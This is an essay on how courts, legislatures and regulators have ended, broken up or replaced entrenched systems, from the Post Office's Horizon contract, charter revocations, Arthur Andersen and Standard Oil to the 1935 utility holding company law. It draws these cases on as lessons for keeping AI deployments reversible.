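# Dismantling systems that society depends on: lessons from charter revocations, breakups and bank closures for keeping AI reversible

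## What it means for society to depend on a system

People come to rely on some organisations and technologies so heavily that ending them seems worse than keeping them, even when they do obvious harm. Governments and courts have still ended, divided or replaced such systems. They have revoked corporate charters, broken up a telephone monopoly, closed failing banks without stopping payments and ordered the removal of a supplier's equipment from national networks. Their successes and failures are relevant to the hospitals, banks and public agencies now adopting artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them may one day need to stop using it.

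The British Post Office depends on Horizon, a computer system supplied by the Japanese firm Fujitsu under an agreement dating from July 1999, to run its more than 11,500 branches. Horizon records sales at the counter and keeps the accounts of subpostmasters, who run branches as their own businesses. Faults in the software created shortfalls in those accounts, and courts convicted people over money that had never gone missing. *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* (Wise, 2026) puts the number of wrongful convictions across the UK between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the authorities had settled 87% of claims and compensation had passed £1.7 billion.

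Subpostmasters proved in group litigation in 2018 and 2019 that errors in the Post Office's Horizon system were causing shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office knew when that case ended that it was time to replace Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*, yet six years later the system was still running branches and producing discrepancies. The Post Office tried to move it from Fujitsu's data centres to a cloud provider, but ran into problems it could not overcome, technically or economically, and went back to Fujitsu.

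In its November 2025 procurement notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*, the Post Office explained why it would pay Fujitsu another £41 million to keep Horizon going until 31 March 2027, and perhaps six to twelve months longer. Horizon is written in outdated languages and combines five systems (financial services, banking, government services, mails and retail) in one rigid structure. Similar products exist, but none would meet all the Post Office's needs without much further development, and switching would mean migrating the data, paying for two systems at once and risking the loss of know-how. The extension brought the contract's total value to £2.479 billion, compared with an original valuation of about £847 million, though some of the increase is inflation.

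The Post Office had an interest in putting this case strongly, because the procurement rule it relied on allows an extension where technical or economic reasons prevent a change of contractor. Some of the difficulty also arose because it started looking for a new operator only in the summer of 2025, less than a year before the contract ran out.

Horizon is an entrenched system, meaning an organisation or technology that its users cannot quickly replace or do without. Entrenchment becomes a public problem when the system carries critical functions. These are services, such as paying out cash in a village with no bank, whose interruption would seriously harm people outside the organisation that provides them. Dismantling means deliberately ending, dividing or replacing an entrenched system. One way to dismantle an organisation is an orderly wind-down, which closes it in planned stages while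 its critical functions continue or move elsewhere.

Reversible deployment is meant to prevent dependence that is hard to undo. A deployment is reversible if its users can withdraw the technology within a set time and at a tolerable cost, and both limits need a figure. A hospital that needs three years to drop its scheduling software can eventually do so, but that would not help in an emergency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a similar test to AI. It argues that handing tasks to machines does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

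### Where entrenchment comes from

A system can become hard to remove for four different reasons, and more than one may apply at once.

- No substitute exists. The Post Office found nothing on the market that did everything Horizon did.
- The skills to work without the system, or without its supplier, have gone. To run Horizon itself, the consultancy Accenture needs Fujitsu to hand over knowledge, ways of working and "key people", as the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* update put it.
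- Contracts and equipment assume it. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small, trusted community, and those conventions still limit the options for securing it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).
- Investors or voters would lose by its removal. Interests opposed to controls on greenhouse gases largely fabricated the scientific controversy over climate change, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

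These kinds of dependence need different remedies. Money and engineers can usually produce a missing substitute. Lost skills return only with training and practice, which includes doing the work without the system from time to time. Contracts must be amended, either one at a time or by legislation. People who stand to lose must be compensated or outvoted. The kinds can be hard to tell apart, because an investor who would lose money if a system were removed has an incentive to cite the lack of a substitute instead.

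### Owner, organisation and function

People arguing about shutting something down tend to confuse its legal owner, the organisation and the function it performs. The owner may be shareholders, a parent company or the state. The organisation consists of staff, machines, premises and routines. The function is the service that people outside receive. Removing one need not remove the others. When a government nationalises a railway, the shareholders lose their ownership, but the same drivers run the same trains the next morning. When a town's last bank closes and the post office starts paying out cash to the bank's customers, the function continues without the organisation.

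The Post Office is now replacing Horizon in layers of this kind. Its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* describes a "walk in and take over" exercise in which Accenture assumes the daily running of the existing system from Fujitsu. Accenture is also developing the back end of a successor, while OneView Commerce supplies the new counter system and Escher supplies a component for configuring transactions. Branches will receive the new system in phases. The operator therefore changes first and the software later, and counter service should continue throughout. That is still uncertain, because the Post Office had not yet agreed a timeline for Fujitsu's exit when it signed with Accenture.

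Defenders of an organisation usually argue that its function is valuable. They are often right, but this settles little until someone has identified what caused the harm. In the Horizon case, the harm came from the software and the conduct of people who believed it over the subpostmasters. Nobody objected to post offices providing cash withdrawals. With an AI system, the possible targets for dismantling are the developer's shareholders, the developer and its models, and the task a model performs, such as sorting patients' messages by urgency. A hospital could lose the model and still sort messages, provided somebody there still knew how to do it.

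### The Collingridge dilemma

Dependence would matter less if people could see the harm coming before they became dependent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they generally cannot. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

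Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today those effects are well known but hard to change, because other technologies grow up around a successful one, and altering it means altering them as well.

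Some of this dependence arises because planners prepare for it. Collingridge called this the hedging circle and used electricity as his example. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast generously and build large power stations. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. He also listed the features that make a mistake slow and expensive to undo: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling recount that he traced these features through high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

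The most serious objection is that regulators have often escaped the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that there is a tension between knowledge and control, but argues that history refutes the extreme claim that control always fails. Some new technologies carry familiar risks. Combustion gives off known pollutants whatever engine it drives, and chemists can predict where they go. Control comes late in such cases (millions of dirty cars reached the road before anyone cleaned them up), but it does catch up. In other cases, control is strong even though knowledge is poor. Nobody can fully calculate how a nuclear reactor might fail, but there are few reactors, competent organisations run them, and engineers build in several layers of protection. The one large commercial reactor failure in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little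 radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero.

This is a good argument against fatalism, but it is weakest for AI. The same article lists AI among the technologies that are hardest to manage, because the name covers many different activities and the risks depend on what people do with them. Rules for the whole category would cover harmless uses and miss harmful ones. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes the dilemma as sharper for AI because firms keep deploying it in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a problem only after significant harm. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

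Collingridge's answer to the problem was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to fix. He called this property corrigibility, and reversible deployment is a form of it. Croy objects that keeping options open costs money, and that early on nobody can say how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be reasonable. Croy argues that prediction improves gradually and, more modestly than Collingridge, that developers should make sure at least some of the options they pursue are corrigible.

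Croy's complaint applies most strongly to technologies that do something wholly new, but people already did much of the work that organisations now hand to AI. An ambulance service that automates its dispatching knows roughly how much harm an hour without dispatching does, because its dispatching has broken down before. It can therefore estimate how much a fallback is worth. A fallback is the arrangement that takes over when a system is no longer available, such as another supplier, an older system or manual work.

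### Too big to fail

Finance has the longest experience of deciding whether society can do without an organisation. The economist Dymski traces the policy debate to September 1984, when the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, used the phrase "too big to fail". *Systemically Important or “Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (Labonte, 2013) defines a financial firm as too big to fail when policymakers judge that its failure would cause unacceptable disruption to the financial system as a whole.

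A large firm's collapse does more damage because it leaves more creditors unpaid and puts more assets on the market at once. A smaller firm can do the same damage if it is closely connected to others, because each firm that was counting on it takes a loss. Officials gave this reason for rescuing the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. RealClearMarkets' *The Importance of a Crisis Narrative* (2010) quotes a press article from the time on institutions that were "too interconnected to be allowed to fail suddenly". Critical functions matter separately from size and interconnection. If two banks are equally large, but one manages investments while the other processes wages for half the employers in a region, the second bank's failure affects people who have never dealt with it.

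Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave his definition in testimony to the commission investigating the financial crisis. As Courthouse News reported it, the definition covers firms whose size, complexity and interconnectedness would make their sudden liquidation harmful to the wider financial system. It concerns only sudden liquidation, so an authority could still close such a firm over two years, moving its critical functions out first.

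Labonte's definition also depends on a judgement made by people under pressure. Bernanke expected few governments to accept "devastating economic costs" when a rescue would cost less. Even if one administration held firm, investors would suspect that the next might not. RealClearMarkets notes that officials in the Bush administration and the Federal Reserve regularly used the interconnection argument to justify the Bear Stearns rescue. They may have been right, but officials who have no workable plan for closing a firm will tend to conclude that it cannot be closed.

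### The order of the work

Taking an entrenched system apart involves a series of jobs, each with precedents of its own.

1. Find the legal authority to end the organisation, for instance by revoking its charter, the grant from a state that brings a corporation into legal existence.
2. Decide whether to divide the firm or to restrain its behaviour.
3. Separate the parts while they are still working, as the American telephone company AT&T had to.
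4. Keep critical functions running during the closure, which bank authorities have practised more than anyone.
5. Hold to the plan under pressure. Regulators set aside their plans for closing large banks in 2023.
6. Replace components that many contracts or networks have in common, such as the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR or the Chinese firm Huawei's telecoms equipment.
7. Withdraw AI models that people already use, as developers did in 2025 and 2026.
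8. Settle who has the power to order an AI system stopped.
9. Deploy AI in critical services in such a way that its users can still take it out.

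## Ending the organisation: charter revocation and corporate convictions

A US state can go to court to revoke a charter it has granted to a corporation. Lawyers call the suit quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority". English kings used it to make towns and lords justify their privileges, and in 1683 Charles II won a judgment that stripped the City of London of its corporate status. *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright* (Hall, 2026) retells this history to argue that American states should revive a remedy they have almost abandoned.

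American legislatures once controlled corporations closely. Each new corporation needed its own statute setting out what it could do, and by 1800 the country had chartered only about 300. The Supreme Court weakened that control in the Dartmouth College case of 1819, ruling that a charter was a contract, which a state could not cancel unless it had reserved the right to do so. Legislators responded by reserving that right in new charters, statutes and state constitutions. By 1995, 49 states and the District of Columbia had statutes for revoking charters.

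### How a state takes back a charter

In most states only the attorney general, usually an elected politician, may sue to revoke a corporation's charter. Wisconsin lets a private person sue if the attorney general refuses. In Michigan, citizens must petition the attorney general or get a court's permission, and those who ask the attorney general to sue may have to cover the state's costs.

The state must then prove that the corporation misused its powers. Under Ohio's current statute, the grounds include breaking the law under which the corporation was formed, ceasing to use its powers, and using a privilege unlawfully. Judges have usually also looked for harm to the public, but have not always asked whether anyone meant to do wrong. In 1901 the Ohio Supreme Court revoked the charter of a savings company that had issued illegal certificates, and held that intent did not matter if the abuse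 was a public one.

Courts have disagreed about how serious misconduct must be to justify revoking a charter. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a chapter of an online law casebook, contrasts the cases of a baseball club and a medical college. A Nashville trial judge revoked the club's charter for playing on Sundays, but the Tennessee Supreme Court restored it in 1912 because the offence was too minor. The Illinois college lost its charter for selling medical degrees to anyone with $25, although no court had found that it had committed a crime.

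A court that finds for the state can dissolve the corporation or take away only the power it abused, which is called partial ouster. In 1936 Ohio asked its Supreme Court to expel a Delaware company that was practising optometry without a licence. The judges let the company stay but barred it from optometry. They could not have dissolved it, because a state can exclude a company chartered elsewhere but cannot end its existence. The statute determines how much choice judges have. In 1988 the Ohio court held that it had to dissolve a company whose founding papers carried forged signatures, whereas Oregon's judges had found in 1947 that their statute let them decide whether to dissolve a company.

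Revocation ends a legal person but leaves its buildings, machines and debts behind. Somebody has to collect the assets, pay the creditors and give the owners what remains. Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2019) allows the state's Court of Chancery to appoint trustees or receivers to do this when it cancels a limited liability company. Hall's best example of this process comes from Puerto Rico, where Congress had barred any agricultural corporation from controlling more than 500 acres. Rubert Hermanos, Inc. owned 12,188. Puerto Rico's Supreme Court dissolved the company and appointed a receiver to run the enterprise until the final settlement, and the US Supreme Court upheld both orders in 1942. The property was then auctioned. This was close to an orderly wind-down, because the estate could keep operating while the receiver settled the company's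 affairs.

Staff and customers have much weaker claims than creditors. An employee can claim unpaid wages but not a job, and a customer can claim money for a broken contract but usually cannot make a receiver keep providing the service. Hall acknowledges the critics' point that past dissolutions sometimes left factories closed and workers dismissed, with investors reluctant to restart the business.

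### The sugar refinery and the oil company

The best-known cases arose from voting trusts. State law in the 1880s generally prevented one corporation from owning shares in another, so when competing companies wanted common control, their shareholders handed their shares to a single board of trustees in return for certificates. The trustees voted all the shares, chose every company's directors and pooled the profits for the certificate holders. Lamoreaux and Philips Sawyer (2019), in *Voting Trusts and Antitrust*, describe how Standard Oil developed the arrangement and how sugar, whisky, lead and cottonseed oil businesses copied it.

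The sugar combination brought about twenty refining companies under a board of eleven men. It had existed for some years and controlled every refinery in New York State before the attorney general took any action. He sued after it bought and immediately closed one of the companies, the North River Sugar Refining Company.

North River's stockholders voted unanimously in April 1887 to join the sugar trust. That November they declared that they had never really agreed to join. Three weeks later they sold all their shares for $325,000 to John Searles, who exchanged them with the trust's board for certificates with a face value of $700,000. The company then argued that it had done nothing wrong, because its owners had only sold their own property and the corporation was a separate legal person.

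The New York Court of Appeals unanimously rejected this argument in 1890. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co*, Judge Finch asked whether the corporation had exceeded its powers and whether doing so had harmed or threatened the public. He found that the supposed sale was really a trust. The buyers had not signed the contract, the board had no money of its own, and the sellers received shares in what they had just sold. Finch held that when every stockholder and director acts together, the corporation has acted, regardless of what its minute book records. The directors could also have refused to register the transfers.

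On harm to the public, Finch reasoned that the state grants charters for the public's benefit. New York allowed manufacturers to merge openly, under a statute that capped the new company's stock at the fair value of the old ones. The refineries had in effect merged without that supervision, and their combined stock was worth about twice as much as the property behind it. Finch found that North River had violated its charter, so he saw no need to decide whether the trust was a monopoly.

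The court affirmed a judgment dissolving the company. Finch called this "corporate death" and said it required grave cause. The dissolution had little practical effect, because North River had already stopped refining on the board's orders and the suit had reached only one member of the combination. In 1891 the owners reorganised as the American Sugar Refining Company, chartered in New Jersey.

Ohio's case concerned a company that was still operating. The Standard Oil Company of Ohio had 35,000 shares. Its owners had transferred 34,993 of them to the nine trustees of the Standard Oil Trust, based in New York, and the directors kept the other seven. The company argued, as North River had, that its shareholders had acted as individuals. Judge Minshall answered for the Ohio Supreme Court in 1892 that a corporation can no more act against the will of its members than a house can act against the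 will of its owner. He found that the trust aimed at a virtual monopoly of petroleum. He allowed that it might have made oil better and cheaper, but said that what mattered in law was what monopolies usually do.

Yet the court did not revoke the charter, because the suit came too late. An Ohio statute barred suits to forfeit a charter if they began more than five years after the wrongful act, and the trust agreements dated from 1882. The attorney general, David Watson, argued that the limit did not bind him and that the state had known nothing of the agreements until late 1889. Minshall rejected both arguments. He found no exception for the attorney general in the statute, and under Ohio law ignorance of the wrongful act extended the deadline only in cases of fraud.

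The same section set a longer limit of twenty years for suits over a particular power that a corporation was exercising. Minshall used it to oust the company from the right to make the trust agreement and the power to perform it. He said the company would be disobeying if it recognised the share transfers to the trustees, registered new ones, paid the trustees dividends, or let them vote in elections of directors.

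The Standard Oil owners announced that they would dissolve the trust, but they took years to finish and kept running the companies together. In 1899 they put the shares into a New Jersey holding company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, which federal courts broke up in 1911. Lamoreaux and Philips Sawyer agree with the historian Bruce Bringhurst that the Ohio court's milder penalty was ineffective. The sugar case suggests that forfeiture might not have worked any better, since New York imposed it and the refiners were back in business under a new charter within a year.

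### New Jersey's offer

Both groups of owners moved to New Jersey because its legislature had begun in 1888 to let corporations hold shares in other corporations. A holding company could now openly control several companies, as the voting trust had done by contract. New Jersey also dropped many of the restrictions that other states imposed, and critics called it "the traitor state". *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* (Noonan, 2012) reports that within about ten years 95% of the country's large corporations had New Jersey charters, and that in 1901 corporate fees and taxes provided 60% of the state's revenue.

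This gave every other attorney general less reason to revoke a charter. If Ohio revoked one, the owners could take out another in New Jersey and go on selling in Ohio. New Jersey would collect their fees, and Ohio would lose the tax and possibly the factories. Other legislatures relaxed their own laws to keep companies from leaving. New Jersey passed strict antitrust statutes in 1913, and large companies turned to Delaware. By 2010 Delaware was collecting more than $750 million a year in corporate licence revenue, though no single firm paid more than $150,000 in annual tax. The state could therefore lose any one company with little effect on its revenue, but it needed to keep its reputation for leaving companies alone.

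The suits stopped partly because of competition between states, but also because they were expensive and the officials who brought them had little money. When Illinois sued the Chicago Gas Trust, a company formed to control all the city's gas distributors, its attorney general had $2,500 for a clerk, $800 for a stenographer, $700 for a porter and $2,000 for everything else. A reform group, the Citizens' Association of Chicago, paid for the extra lawyer. Political pressure mattered too. The Republican organiser Marcus Hanna wrote to Watson, Ohio's attorney general, that involving his office in such a suit was "a great mistake". A later Ohio attorney general claimed that Watson had been offered bribes six times to drop the Standard Oil case.

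The political scientist Paul Nolette counts only four more of these suits against trusts after the first wave. States largely stopped dissolving corporations, but Lamoreaux and Philips Sawyer warn against concluding that they simply gave up on competition. Many kept antitrust laws that applied to holding companies, and judges increasingly let minority shareholders sue their own companies over anticompetitive deals.

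### Backpage and the National Rifle Association

Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse or misuse of its powers. Noonan could find no use of this power after the 1950s, when the targets were small non-profits, a club that served alcohol at forbidden hours and a group that resisted desegregation. Limited liability companies (LLCs) have a certificate of formation instead of a charter, and Delaware had no equivalent power over them until July 2018.

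Delaware first used this power against Backpage, a website known for advertising prostitution and for its part in sex trafficking. Federal prosecutors indicted its executives and shut the site down in 2018, but according to WHYY's *Court orders Backpage.com to give up LLC formations in Delaware*, the company was still able to renew its Delaware registration. The state sued that November. In June 2019, four linked companies agreed to a judgment cancelling their certificates, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019).

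The cancellation would take effect only 31 days after the federal criminal case ended. The US Attorney in Arizona had asked for the delay so that the prosecution and related claims by third parties could finish first. By then the site was closed, the company had agreed to forfeit its assets and its former chief executive had pleaded guilty. Criminal law had ended the business, and cancelling the certificates removed the legal entities that remained. The judgment set a precedent, but it does not show how to revoke the charter of a company that is still trading.

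New York's attorney general, Letitia James, tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, which New York had chartered in 1871. She sued in August 2020, alleging that four officers had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit. Five months later, the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would reincorporate there. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy case in May 2021, finding that the group had filed it to gain an advantage over James.

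In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed New York Attorney General Letitia James's claim to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), but let other parts of her lawsuit continue. Nonprofit Issues' *NY AG May Not Sue to Dissolve National Rifle Association* quotes his reasons. The alleged wrongs had mainly hurt the NRA, its members and its donors, and narrower orders could remedy them. James had not alleged that the group existed mainly to carry out misconduct, or that it could no longer do legitimate work. Dissolution might also burden the speech and assembly rights of millions of members, and for that reason, as Courthouse News reported, Cohen thought it "should be the last option, not the first".

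The ruling was consistent with the old cases, since Finch had made the same distinction in 1890 when he wrote that the state should not step into private quarrels. The narrower orders were still useful. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's former chief executive, should repay more than $4 million, and Cohen later barred him from paid work for the group for ten years.

### Could revocation come back?

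For forty years, courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court abolished the rule in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Hall expects federal regulation to weaken as a result and sees an opportunity for the states, believing the justices want to return power to them.

*Loper Bright* is a weak basis for this hope, because it concerns who interprets federal statutes, and the states never lost their power over charters. Hall's stronger argument is that large companies can treat fines as a cost of business. The Ohio Supreme Court made the same point in 1900, when it closed a dairy company that coloured margarine to look like butter and said a small fine would not deter a wealthy firm. Constitutional objections to charter revocation have mostly failed. The US Supreme Court held in 1912 that a quo warranto suit is a civil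 matter and does not prevent a separate criminal prosecution for the same acts.

Private citizens usually cannot sue to revoke a charter, and an elected attorney general may not want to. In California, a citizens' group failed to persuade the attorney general to act against the oil company Unocal over its environmental record and its conduct abroad. Critics of revocation argue that the present system, in which regulators punish misconduct and states leave charters alone, has supported economic growth. Hall concedes that reviving charter revocation might "fail spectacularly", and that owners may simply reincorporate in another state.

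Noonan proposes that Congress authorise federal courts to revoke a state charter, normally after a third serious conviction within ten years, and forbid every state to issue a replacement. For five to ten years, the old directors could not form a majority on another company's board, and key senior officers could not work together. The wind-down is the weak part of the plan, because the company could keep running until its charter next came up for renewal, and most modern corporations have charters that never expire. Congress would also have to override the states in a field they have run for more than two centuries.

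### Arthur Andersen and the fear of collateral damage

Prosecutors can end a firm without revoking its charter. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in late 2001. The Justice Department investigated Andersen for destroying Enron documents and, when plea talks broke down, charged it with one count of obstructing justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). A jury convicted the firm in June 2002. Because federal rules barred convicted felons from auditing public companies, Andersen agreed to stop doing so by the end of August.

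Andersen had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, some 28,000 of them in the United States. By 2005 about 200 were left, dealing mostly with lawsuits. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction that year, but the firm had no business left to restore. O'Connell and Patry explain in *Andersen v. U.S* that the trial judge's instructions to the jury had not accurately conveyed what the witness-tampering statute required.

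The job figures overstate the harm to staff, since many partners and employees moved to rival firms, often taking their clients with them. The figures also don't measure the effect of the conviction alone, because clients had begun leaving over Enron before the trial and more left after the indictment. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes the law professor Samuel Buell, a former Enron prosecutor, who described the firm as "already gravely wounded" by the fraud. He noted that the oil company BP and the engineering group Siemens had survived convictions.

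Prosecutors nevertheless concluded that charging a large company could put it out of business. They increasingly used deferred prosecution agreements, under which they file a charge but suspend it for a fixed period. The company admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charge if it complies with the agreement.

The British bank HSBC signed the best-known of these agreements in December 2012. It admitted failures that had allowed drug traffickers to launder at least $881 million, paid $1.92 billion, and accepted a monitor for five years. Lanny Breuer, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, said that criminal charges would almost certainly have made HSBC lose its American banking licence and destabilised the banking system. British officials had given American officials similar warnings. A congressional staff report later disclosed that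 the department's money-laundering prosecutors had recommended charges but its leaders had overruled them. The department dropped the case when the agreement expired in 2017.

Critics called such banks "too big to jail", a phrase that covers individuals as well as firms. *The Financial Crisis on Trial* (2021) records that the federal government collected hundreds of billions of dollars in fines from dozens of corporations between 2008 and 2019, while no senior banker was convicted. Others object that a deferred charge carries less stigma than a conviction and so deters less, though Alexander and Arlen reply that this objection depends on unexamined assumptions.

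### What happened to convicted companies

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, noticed that nobody had checked whether convictions destroy companies. He traced what happened to each publicly traded company in law professor Brandon Garrett's database of organisational convictions that was convicted between 2001 and 2010.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports what happened to 51 convicted companies, based on Markoff's draft. Thirty-six were still in business on the same stock exchange and had not merged or changed their names. Eleven had merged or been bought in circumstances that did not suggest failure. Four had failed, and Markoff concluded that none had done so because of its conviction. He also found that many plea agreements imposed compliance programmes, which defenders of deferred prosecution had cited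 as a reason to prefer it.

These results undermine the claim that a conviction usually destroys a company, but they are weaker evidence about the companies prosecutors feared for most. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and if they gave deferred prosecution agreements to firms that looked fragile, the convicted firms would be the sturdier ones. Andersen is missing from the sample because it was a partnership with no traded shares. The sample is also small. Even if the 51 companies were a random draw, finding no failures caused by conviction among them would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%. Markoff also had to judge for himself why the four had failed.

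Markoff made an exception for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, and advised prosecutors to reserve deferred prosecution agreements for them. Andersen fits because its core business was auditing public companies, which a convicted felon could not do. A bank that stands to lose its licence also fits, so Markoff's evidence does not show that Breuer was wrong about HSBC.

Later events suggest that Breuer treated the loss of a licence as more automatic than it is. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions in 2014 and paid almost $9 billion, but regulators chose not to withdraw its licence. New York's regulator instead suspended some of the bank's dollar-clearing business for a year, starting six months after the plea. Much of the damage that prosecutors fear from a conviction depends on what other officials then decide, and prosecutors can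 settle that with them beforehand.

### When a revocation will be empty

Revoking a charter achieves little if the owners can collect the assets and take out a new charter elsewhere. An attorney general therefore needs to know who will hold the machinery, customer contracts and brand after dissolution, and whether the order restricts those people or only the dissolved company. Corporate groups make it harder to stop the owners from starting again. BP's North American arm was a Maryland corporation and one of thirteen domestic subsidiaries of a British parent, so Maryland could have dissolved it, but the parent would have been free to form another.

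The Puerto Rican land case was better in this respect. The 500-acre limit applied to every agricultural corporation operating on the island, wherever it was chartered, so Rubert Hermanos could not have escaped it by reincorporating in New Jersey. Revocation was only the means of enforcing the limit.

A revocation can also fail because nobody has arranged for the work to continue. The smooth dissolutions are poor evidence about this risk, because there was often no work to hand over. North River had stopped refining and Backpage had closed. The Chicago Gas Trust was a holding company, so the companies that supplied the gas could carry on without it. Andersen, however, was auditing more than two thousand public companies, and they found new auditors within months because four similar firms could take them on.

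That remedy was harder to repeat. In 2005 the Justice Department was investigating KPMG, one of those four, for selling illegal tax shelters. Officials and investors worried that a conviction would leave only three firms able to audit the largest companies. KPMG received a deferred prosecution agreement and paid $456 million.

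## Deciding whether to break up a firm or restrain it

Revoking a charter ends a firm's legal existence, whereas antitrust law acts on the business itself. Section 2 of the federal Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolisation, and a judge who finds that a firm has broken it must decide how to restore competition. A structural remedy divides the firm or makes it sell a part, while a conduct remedy leaves it whole and restricts its behaviour. Usman explains in *Breaking Up Big Tech* that conduct remedies try to stop a firm from doing particular things, while structural remedies try to make those things impossible or unprofitable.

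A breakup takes the most work at the start, while the parts separate, and a judge can mostly leave the successor firms alone afterwards. A conduct order is easier to begin, but somebody has to watch the firm for as long as the order lasts, because the firm still has the same reasons to misbehave.

The choice depends largely on whether the firm has units that could already run as separate businesses. Disruptive Competition Project's *The Great Antitrust Breakup* argues that Standard Oil and AT&T had such units and that most firms do not. The American Tobacco Company lacked them. By the time the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1911, a single department bought the leaf for all its brands, and each factory made particular products regardless of who had once owned it. According to American Action Forum's *A History of Failure*, the government spent eight months negotiating over factories, warehouses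 and brand names, and afterwards neither cigarette prices nor the prices paid to farmers changed much. Usman points to a newer difficulty with internet companies. Many fund a free service with advertising, so a court that separated the two might leave the service with no income.

The main weakness of conduct orders is that they are hard to supervise. The Supreme Court warned in 2021 that a judge is "unlikely to be an effective day-to-day enforcer of a detailed decree". This warning applies most strongly to orders that tell a firm how to run its software for years, though judges usually quote it as a reason for caution about any remedy.

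Delay matters too, because a monopoly case can take five years to reach a remedy and two more on appeal. By then, the market may have changed so much that the order no longer fits it.

### Standard Oil, 1911

In 1906 the federal government sued Standard Oil of New Jersey, the holding company into which the owners had moved their shares after the Ohio court's order of 1892. A lower court ordered a breakup in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1911.

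The Supreme Court extended the company's deadline to comply from the lower court's thirty days to six months. It also removed a ban on the group's interstate oil trade during the breakup, because cutting off so much of the country's supply might seriously harm the public.

Standard Oil was easy to divide on paper because its New Jersey parent company mostly held shares in subsidiaries that had their own refineries, pipelines and managers. The parent distributed those shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, which left 34 separate companies without anyone having to find a buyer or close a refinery.

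After the breakup, the same shareholders owned all 34 of Standard Oil's successors. John D. Rockefeller had about a quarter of the parent's shares and received about a quarter of its stake in each successor. Many of the successors sold in different parts of the country, so they had little reason to compete at first. The American Action Forum reports that later research found little effect on consumer prices. This is partly because new oilfields in Texas had already brought in rivals, and Standard's share of refining had fallen from around 90% to roughly two-thirds before the court acted.

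### The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935

Congress dismantled the electricity and gas empires by statute. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity business through pyramids of companies, each controlling those below it. If half the voting shares are enough to control a company, an investor who owns half of one holding company, which owns half of another, which owns half of a local power company, controls that power company with an effective stake of one-eighth of its voting shares (½ × ½ × ½). Real pyramids had more layers, and bonds and non-voting shares supplied much of the capital, so the controlling stake could be far smaller.

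State regulators set the local utility's prices but could not regulate a parent company in another state that charged the utility for management, engineering and loans. When Samuel Insull's utility group collapsed in 1932, hundreds of thousands of investors lost money.

Opponents used the name "death sentence" for a clause in President Franklin Roosevelt's bill that would have abolished most of these holding companies by 1940. The clause survived in the Senate by one vote and failed in the House. A Senate investigation led by Hugo Black found that the industry had sent Congress thousands of telegrams signed with the names of people who had never agreed to them. The compromise that became law in August 1935 was still called the "death sentence", but it allowed holding companies to exist in a much reduced form.

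Dismantling went in stages:

1. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Many refused until the Supreme Court upheld this requirement in 1938.
2. From January 1938 the SEC examined each group. A holding company could keep one integrated system, meaning connected plants and lines serving a single area. It could keep another only if that system was nearby and could not stand alone without a substantial loss of economies. No more than two layers of holding company could sit above a local utility.
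3. A group could propose its own plan, by selling subsidiaries or distributing their shares. If it did not, the SEC held a hearing and issued an order.
4. The group then had a year to comply, and the SEC could add one more. If it still held out, a federal court could take possession of its assets and appoint a trustee.

The companies fought the clause until 1946, when the Supreme Court upheld it in a case brought by the North American Company, whose system had about 80 companies in 17 states. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

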